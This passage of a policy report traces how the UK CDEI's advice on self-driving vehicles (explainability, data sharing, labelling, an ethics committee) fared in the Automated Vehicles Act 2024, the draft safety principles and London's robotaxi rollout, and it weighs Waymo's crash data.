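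CDEI recommended that companies design their vehicles so that someone can reconstruct the key decisions that led to a collision, near miss or other reportable event. The reconstruction would have to be good enough to find the cause and fix it. Near misses are more common than crashes, so companies can learn from them before anyone is injured. Companies would also have to explain a vehicle's decisions in set test scenarios before it could be authorised.

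CDEI based its standard on how human drivers are treated, asking for about as much explanation as courts and regulators now need to hold a driver to account. This is sensible, since drivers cannot fully explain their own perception either, but the standard may still be hard to meet. CDEI accepted that nobody may be able to say with certainty why an image-recognition system mistook one object for another, but it was reassured that the software controlling speed and direction often followed explicit rules. That would be little help with a vehicle that had also learned its steering and braking from examples. CDEI said in an accompanying blog post, *Driving responsible innovation in self-driving vehicles* (2022), that it was exploring pilot projects on explainability with companies.

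CDEI wanted companies to share safety data with regulators, crash investigators and competitors so that other companies could learn from it. The data needed a common format because companies defined a reportable incident in widely different ways. CDEI drew on aviation, where investigators have encouraged airlines to treat any accident as everyone's problem. But it also saw some value in competition, since star ratings from crash tests have pushed car makers to exceed the legal minimum. It settled on having companies share safety data but compete on how safe their vehicles are.

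Privacy concerns could limit the sharing of safety data, because the vehicles' cameras film people in the street who have not agreed to it. Manufacturers and technical experts told CDEI that companies could very probably blur faces during recording without affecting the driving. CDEI recommended this, and warned regulators not to let companies use privacy as an excuse for withholding safety data.

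### Pedestrians, training data and trials

A vehicle may be less reliable around people who rarely appear in its training data. CDEI cited an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman of a system that failed to recognise people in high-visibility clothing because its developers had avoided construction sites during testing. People in wheelchairs could be at similar risk. CDEI wanted companies to report how well their training data matched the conditions in which their vehicles would operate, and to report again if those conditions changed substantially. Once the vehicles were in use, regulators would also collect data on who was harmed. If nothing else worked, regulators could recall the vehicles or withdraw their authorisation.

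The company might instead try to make people easier to detect, for example by asking cyclists to carry an electronic beacon. CDEI said that companies should never require vulnerable road users to wear or carry such a device. Without this rule, a company could blame a pedestrian for being hard to see. If people chose to use a device, the company should still use any extra safety it offered. CDEI also warned that spending public money on special infrastructure could damage trust if only a minority benefited.

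Trials raise a similar problem, since the people around a test vehicle have not agreed to take part and cannot easily opt out. Trials can also gradually turn into ordinary services as companies add vehicles, extend their routes, start carrying passengers and remove the safety driver. CDEI recommended a new safety assessment when this happens, and said no company should remove the safety driver from a vehicle the regulator had not authorised. It wanted companies to consult local communities before a trial and let the answers affect when, where and how fast the vehicles drove. Councils may lack the staff to monitor all this, so CDEI asked the government to support them.

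### The argument over labelling

CDEI recommended that self-driving vehicles carry clear labels, and that vehicles a person can also drive signal whether the person or the system is in control. The main argument is that people have a right to know what they are sharing the road with, even if labels have no effect on safety. This argument rests partly on a robotics principle from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, that robots should not deceive people about being machines.

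Labels could also have practical benefits. Self-driving vehicles do not always behave as drivers expect, and CDEI suspected that confusion about their very cautious manoeuvres had contributed to some low-speed crashes blamed on human drivers. Many of the vehicles are now recognisable by their sensors, but these are likely to shrink until people can no longer see them. HERE Technologies' *Debate worth having* (2022), a mapping company's blog post on labelling, describes a police officer in San Francisco who signalled to a car to stop because its headlights seemed to be off. He discovered that nobody was in it only when he came close, but he might have known sooner if the car had been labelled.

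The same post quotes Stilgoe as writing that an engineer might care only about what the vehicle does, but "others will want to know who or what is in control". He gave the example of a pedestrian crossing, where people make eye contact with a driver to check that they have been seen, and the driver may wave them across. He argued that such encounters may need to be redesigned if no driver is there to respond.

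Most experts in the project's survey expected people to take advantage of labelled vehicles by stepping or cutting in front of them. This objection to labelling is plausible, but weaker for vehicles that people can already recognise by their sensors. Some of the behaviour may also be harmless, since pedestrians with priority at a crossing are entitled to expect vehicles to stop.

Companies also worry that labels will distort their data by changing how other people behave around their vehicles. This concern supports consistent labelling more than it counts against labels, because if the vehicles will be labelled in service, developers need to know how people behave around labelled ones.

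The most serious objection to labelling the vehicles is that it could shift responsibility onto other road users. Drivers give extra room to learners with L-plates and move aside for ambulances. If a label creates a similar expectation, a company could argue after a collision that the pedestrian should have been more careful. CDEI took this seriously, but concluded that the vehicles will change everyone's responsibilities anyway and that it is better for this to happen openly. The law could also state that a label does not reduce the company's duties, though juries, insurers and newspapers might still blame the pedestrian.

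CDEI was more cautious about displays that tell pedestrians when to cross than about labels, which only identify the vehicle. People have to notice, understand and trust a display's message, and a child or a blind person might miss it. A company could also use a display to excuse unsafe driving. Researchers are still studying these displays. *eHMI for All* (2026) used virtual reality to investigate how they affect pedestrians, cyclists and people driving ordinary cars, while *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) examines whether the field is converging, diverging or stalling.

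Experiments on displays cannot settle the argument over labels, because people may respond to a message even if knowing that the vehicle drives itself would not change what they do. A more direct test would run identical vehicles with and without a label, in random order, and count how often people step out in front of them or cut in. Whether labels make roads safer remains uncertain. For now, the right to know is the better-supported part of CDEI's case, and the project's survey had found that most of the British public agreed with that principle.

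### The Committee on AV Ethics and Safety

CDEI left many of the hardest details to a proposed Committee on AV (automated vehicle) Ethics and Safety, or CAVES. The committee would advise on how to label the vehicles, how much explanation regulators need, and whether the vehicles should treat some road users differently, for example by giving children more room. A permanent subcommittee representing different groups of road users would advise on road rules and which rules should take priority.

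The members would include experts in engineering, AI, human behaviour, transport planning, road safety, ethics and public engagement, and at least one specialist in disability. There would also be lay members, who could speak for groups such as pedestrians and cyclists. A lay member might ask why a vehicle should follow a road rule that the engineers had taken for granted. CDEI modelled the group on the scientific committees that advise the Food Standards Agency, including the one on novel foods.

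CAVES would report to the transport secretary and send its advice to the department and the regulators at the same time, so neither could filter what the other saw. Its reports and minutes would normally be public, though it could hold some discussions in private. It would review regulators' decisions and tell the department whether they struck the right balance between innovation and safety.

The committee could not make policy or overrule the transport secretary. CDEI wanted its advice to be "contestable", meaning that others could argue with it. This makes sense for questions that depend on values as well as expertise. If ministers decide how much risk pedestrians should bear, Parliament can question them and voters can remove them, but nobody elects an expert committee. Public minutes would still give the committee some influence, because a minister who ignored its advice would have to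 do so openly.

The arrangement still had weaknesses. The unit that commissioned the report would manage the committee, and that unit was part of a government that wanted to make Britain the best place in the world to deploy the vehicles. CDEI also proposed that CAVES have no statutory basis, so ministers could set it up without waiting for Parliament, but they could also abolish it or never create it. Without the committee, somebody else would have to work out the details of labelling and explainability that CDEI had left to it.

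## The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 and what became of the advice

On 16 November 2022, three months after CDEI published its report, Stilgoe gave evidence to the House of Commons Transport Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the transport department. He told them that developers usually justified self-driving vehicles by citing safety, and sometimes mentioned efficiency, congestion or sustainability. He considered all of these benefits possible but unproven, and thought the question for policy was what it would take to achieve them fairly.

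He was sceptical that self-driving services would save money, because they have to pay for sensors, remote operators and customer support. Companies such as Uber had reasoned that removing the driver should make rides cheaper, since the driver accounts for most of the cost. A self-driving service might help an area that could no longer sustain a bus route, but in London it might replace public transport and add to congestion.

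Stilgoe wanted the government to regulate early. He said that if it waited, Britain might end up with technology that suited its cities badly and was less safe than it could have been. Becky Guy of the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, who gave evidence beside him, saw some sense in letting other countries discover the problems first. Waiting would spare Britain some mistakes, but it would learn little from other countries about problems specific to British roads.

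Stilgoe's model for data sharing was aviation. He argued that air travel became much safer during the twentieth century partly because investigators put learning ahead of blame and governments did not let airlines withhold data as proprietary. He wanted governments to have the same right to data from self-driving vehicles after a crash or even a near miss. Ian Wainwright, a freight consultant, warned that transport companies already guard data about their costs and service levels.

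Stilgoe also asked who would pay to adapt the roads. Clearer signs and lane markings would help everyone, whereas 5G coverage on every road might help only self-driving vehicles. He thought companies should pay for whatever infrastructure their trials needed. He worried that once the technology worked somewhere, councils would come under pressure to fund expensive upgrades that benefited few people.

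### What the committee took up

The House of Commons Transport Committee's *Self-driving vehicles*, published in September 2023, cites Stilgoe on zebra crossings, data sharing and infrastructure, among other subjects. It concludes that wide access to data must take priority over commercial confidentiality, which is close to his position. Insurers had also asked for access to collision data, so the agreement does not prove that Stilgoe persuaded the MPs.

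The MPs also said that self-driving vehicles should not impose new responsibilities on pedestrians or limit their access to roads. They wanted a Bill in the next session of Parliament. On infrastructure, they repeated Stilgoe's question about who would benefit but did not settle who should pay. They recommended making the vehicles' needs an integral part of infrastructure planning. The minister ruled out a dedicated budget for preparing the roads.

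Their sharpest criticism was of the government's safety standard, which they called "too weak and too vague".

### The careful and competent driver standard

In August 2022 the government proposed that self-driving vehicles should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. In the government's consultation, 56% of respondents supported the proposal and 39% opposed it, according to the Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Consultation* (2026).

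Stilgoe told the MPs that matching even "the most careful, competent human driver might not satisfy people". He argued that nobody yet knew how much risk the public would accept, and that a minister would struggle to defend a death by pointing to better averages. He did not propose another standard. The committee went further and called the careful, competent driver standard too weak. Other witnesses had asked for a stricter one, and one engineer said the phrase would be hard to implement. When MPs asked for a definition, an official said a careful, competent driver would not speed, jump a red light or crowd a cyclist when overtaking.

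The Bill reached the House of Lords in November 2023 without the standard. It required only that the government's safety principles aim to make the roads safer than they would otherwise be. In committee in January 2024, ministers resisted a Labour amendment on safety standards, preferring to leave the matter to guidance. But at report stage on 6 February, the transport minister Lord Davies of Gower moved an amendment requiring the principles to aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers". Another government amendment required both Houses to approve the first set of principles.

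Hansard also records that Lord Davies rejected a proposal from Lord Berkeley, a Labour peer, that a vehicle should have to drive well enough to pass the human driving test without a fault. Under the proposal, ministers could later replace this standard with a measured risk per mile. Lord Davies replied that the test would hold vehicles to the standard of a novice, and that a purely statistical definition would ignore the role of public confidence in deciding what is safe. Stilgoe also thought acceptable risk was a political question, but he doubted that the government's chosen standard would earn public confidence.

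Later research offers the standard some support. In six workshops that the department commissioned in three places, participants were moderately positive about the standard, especially once they understood that it was stricter than average driving, but they found its wording ambiguous. A separate study by DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase support for the vehicles. These findings do not resolve Stilgoe's doubt, because people who accept a phrase in a workshop may react differently after a self-driving vehicle has killed someone.

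### Four votes against an advisory council

The other dispute was about who should advise the government as it wrote the detailed rules. Lord Liddle, for Labour, said in January 2024, in the debates collected in Hansard's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate* (2023), that he supported the technology but feared a poorly handled introduction would cause a public backlash and delay it by years. He wanted trade unions involved because bus and delivery jobs were at stake, and cyclists because they were among the people most at risk. Baroness Brinton, a Liberal Democrat, added that disabled people needed to help design the system from the start.

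The amendment gave the government six months to set up a statutory council. According to the House of Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Marshalled List of Amendments*, the council's members would represent road users, road safety groups, disabled people, workers, the industry, the emergency services and highway authorities. The council would receive reports from the department and report regularly to Parliament.

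Lord Davies objected that the council's remit was too wide for a group of its size, and that it would need supporting staff and create unnecessary bureaucracy. He said Parliament and the new incident inspectors would provide independent scrutiny, and that the department already had an expert advisory panel including the RAC Foundation, disability advisers, academics and engineers. The House of Lords' *Automated Vehicles Bill undergoes further Lords scrutiny* (2024) reports that peers rejected the council by 204 votes to 200, in the only vote at that stage. Conservatives cast 184 of the votes against it.

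The minister had a point about the remit, which covered any public policy related to the vehicles, but his alternatives were weaker. Inspectors investigate incidents after they happen, and MPs and peers have little time for questions such as how a vehicle should treat a child at a crossing. The existing panel could advise on these, but it did not represent as many groups as the proposed council.

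CDEI's proposed committee, CAVES, would also have brought in outsiders, but as experts and lay members advising the transport secretary, whereas the council would have consisted of interest groups and reported to Parliament. The similarity between the two bodies is not proof that Lord Liddle took the idea from CDEI. CAVES needed no legislation, so ministers could still have created it after the Lords vote. Labour, which supplied 112 of the 200 votes for the council, entered government five months after that vote. Its June 2026 outline of the safety framework lists vehicle approval, authorisation, continuing regulation and independent investigation, but no advisory committee.

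### What the Act kept

The Bill became law on 20 May 2024. Ministers presented it as carrying out the Law Commissions' recommendations, so a provision that resembles CDEI's advice, or Stilgoe's, may have come from the Commissions. The text of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) shows which proposals became law, but not who originated them.

| Recommendation | Outcome in the Act |
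| --- | --- |
| Safety principles | Adopted as a duty on the government, which must write them (section 2) |
| Independent incident investigation | Adopted, with some procedures left to regulations (sections 60–77) |
| Data sharing | Powers adopted, specific duties left to regulations and permits (sections 14, 42 and 88) |
| Limits on marketing terms | Adopted, with the list of restricted terms left to regulations (sections 78–79) |
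| Labelling of vehicles | Dropped as a statutory duty |
| Advisory committee | Dropped |

The section on safety principles places duties on the minister who writes them rather than setting a standard for each vehicle. Each vehicle must be able to travel to "an acceptably safe standard" and with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The assessment depends on where and in what circumstances the vehicle will drive itself, which the authorisation must specify. The Act therefore incorporates the concept of an operational design domain, though it does not use the term.

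The provisions on investigation come closest to the aviation model. Inspectors will try to find out what caused an incident, not who was to blame, and they can also investigate incidents that could have caused damage but didn't. They can demand information and, usually with a warrant, search premises. Lord Davies traced this part of the Bill to a Law Commission recommendation. The inspectors will be civil servants, like those who investigate air, rail and marine accidents, and the rules on publishing their reports will come later.

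The Act is more cautious about data. It allows the government to make companies collect information and share it with public authorities or other businesses, but does not itself require them to share any particular data. Anyone who receives the information commits an offence by passing it on without authority. By default, the Act also prohibits disclosures that would harm a company's commercial interests, unless regulations override this or disclosure is reasonably judged necessary. The Transport Committee had wanted safety to take priority over confidentiality as a rule, but whether it does will depend on the regulations.

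Similarly, the Act does not expressly require companies to make their vehicles' decisions explainable, although the government can demand information to investigate "whether, how or why" a vehicle broke a traffic rule. Ministers could make explainability a condition of authorisation.

They could probably do the same for labelling. The Act regulates "symbols or marks" only in advertising and sales. A company that uses a restricted term for a vehicle without authorisation, or misleads drivers into thinking such a vehicle can drive itself, will commit an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. These rules protect the people who buy and use the vehicles, but do not help a pedestrian tell whether an approaching car is driving itself.

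### The draft principles

More than two years after the Act passed, most of this system was still not in force. The government had once promised self-driving vehicles on British roads by 2025. In its *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, which ran in summer 2025, it instead aimed to have the secondary legislation ready by the second half of 2027. The Department for Transport published a draft Statement of Safety Principles for consultation in June 2026. The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until both Houses approve a final version.

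The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level consistent with the Act's wording. The Department for Transport argues that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that demanding one would delay the vehicles and make Britain's rules inconsistent with a planned United Nations regulation. It also rejects a numerical target, because early services will be too small to produce statistically meaningful results.

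Instead, ten principles describe how the vehicles should behave. They should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, anticipate hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, and drive predictably. They should also improve safety for all, take care around vulnerable road users, respond to the emergency services, stay within their design limits and suit the territory where they operate. The principles make the standard less vague than it was in 2022. But the department assumes that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers do. It can check this only once the vehicles are in use, through the annual performance reports the Act requires.

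One principle concerns the uneven distribution of risk that CDEI had warned about. The consultation says overall gains should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group, which might still allow a small increase for pedestrians. The department left explainability out of the principles, saying other parts of the framework would deal with it better.

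### Permits and the London taxis

The Act's permit scheme for passenger services came into force early. Since 15 May 2026 the government has been able to grant permits for services using vehicles designed to drive themselves, or vehicles on trial for that purpose. A permit exempts the service from taxi, private hire and bus law. A service resembling a taxi needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London (TfL). If the authority does not reply within six weeks, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. Permit holders must publish reports on how they protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people.

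London's first commercial service took another route. Ingham (2026), in *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London*, reported in August that TfL had granted private hire licences to Uber cars using software from Wayve, a British company. The service began at the start of September with a driver ready to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the law requires a driver because the cars are licensed as private hire vehicles. Under the Act's definition, the cars are not travelling autonomously, because a person is monitoring them and ready to take over.

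Waymo also plans a London service. Nobody was using the permit route in early September, so any taxi service Waymo ran then would have needed a driver too. Kersley (2026) reported that month, in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, that driverless taxis would not reach London in 2026, and blamed infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle at City Hall. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considered the criteria for consenting to such services, including road danger, congestion, accessibility and the emergency services.

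### A social experiment and Waymo's crash record

In February 2026 Stilgoe described the London rollout in the Guardian as a "fascinating social experiment". The strongest reply is that Waymo has already run much of the experiment in the United States, with good results. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers did. They had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. A separate analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the general driving population.

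The differences are large, and the fall in pedestrian injuries is directly relevant to the fear that the vehicles will endanger people outside them. Some of the miles were driven in San Francisco, whose busy streets are a better guide to central London than suburban Phoenix is. Waymo supplied the data for both analyses, but insurance claims are a useful check because other people have a financial reason to make them.

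The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. In evidence to MPs, the former transport department scientist David Metz said that Britain has about one road death for every 140 million miles driven. At that rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.4 deaths in 56.7 million miles, with about a two-in-three chance of causing none. Showing that the vehicles did no worse would take about 420 million miles without a death.

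The comparison is also with human drivers in general, while the Act refers to careful and competent ones. A vehicle could be much safer than the first group but only slightly safer than the second. British roads have a lower death rate per mile than American ones, so the same vehicle would have less room to improve on human drivers in Britain. Waymo's record is also not evidence about Wayve, which uses different software and still has drivers in its London cars to correct it.

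London's streets will test the vehicles in other ways. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) describes a medieval maze of cars, buses, cyclists and jaywalking pedestrians. Wainwright had told MPs that Phoenix has plenty of pavements but almost nobody on them, because of the heat. Another witness described a European trial in which people stepped in front of the vehicles because they knew the vehicles would stop. This behaviour might cause few injuries but still delay buses or lead to calls for barriers, and crash statistics would not record either effect.

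The government's draft principles would limit how far a company could rely on American results. Under them, any comparison with human drivers should come from similar places and circumstances, and should adequately represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Waymo's published record gives good reason to expect its vehicles to be safer than the average driver in London, but it does not meet these requirements.
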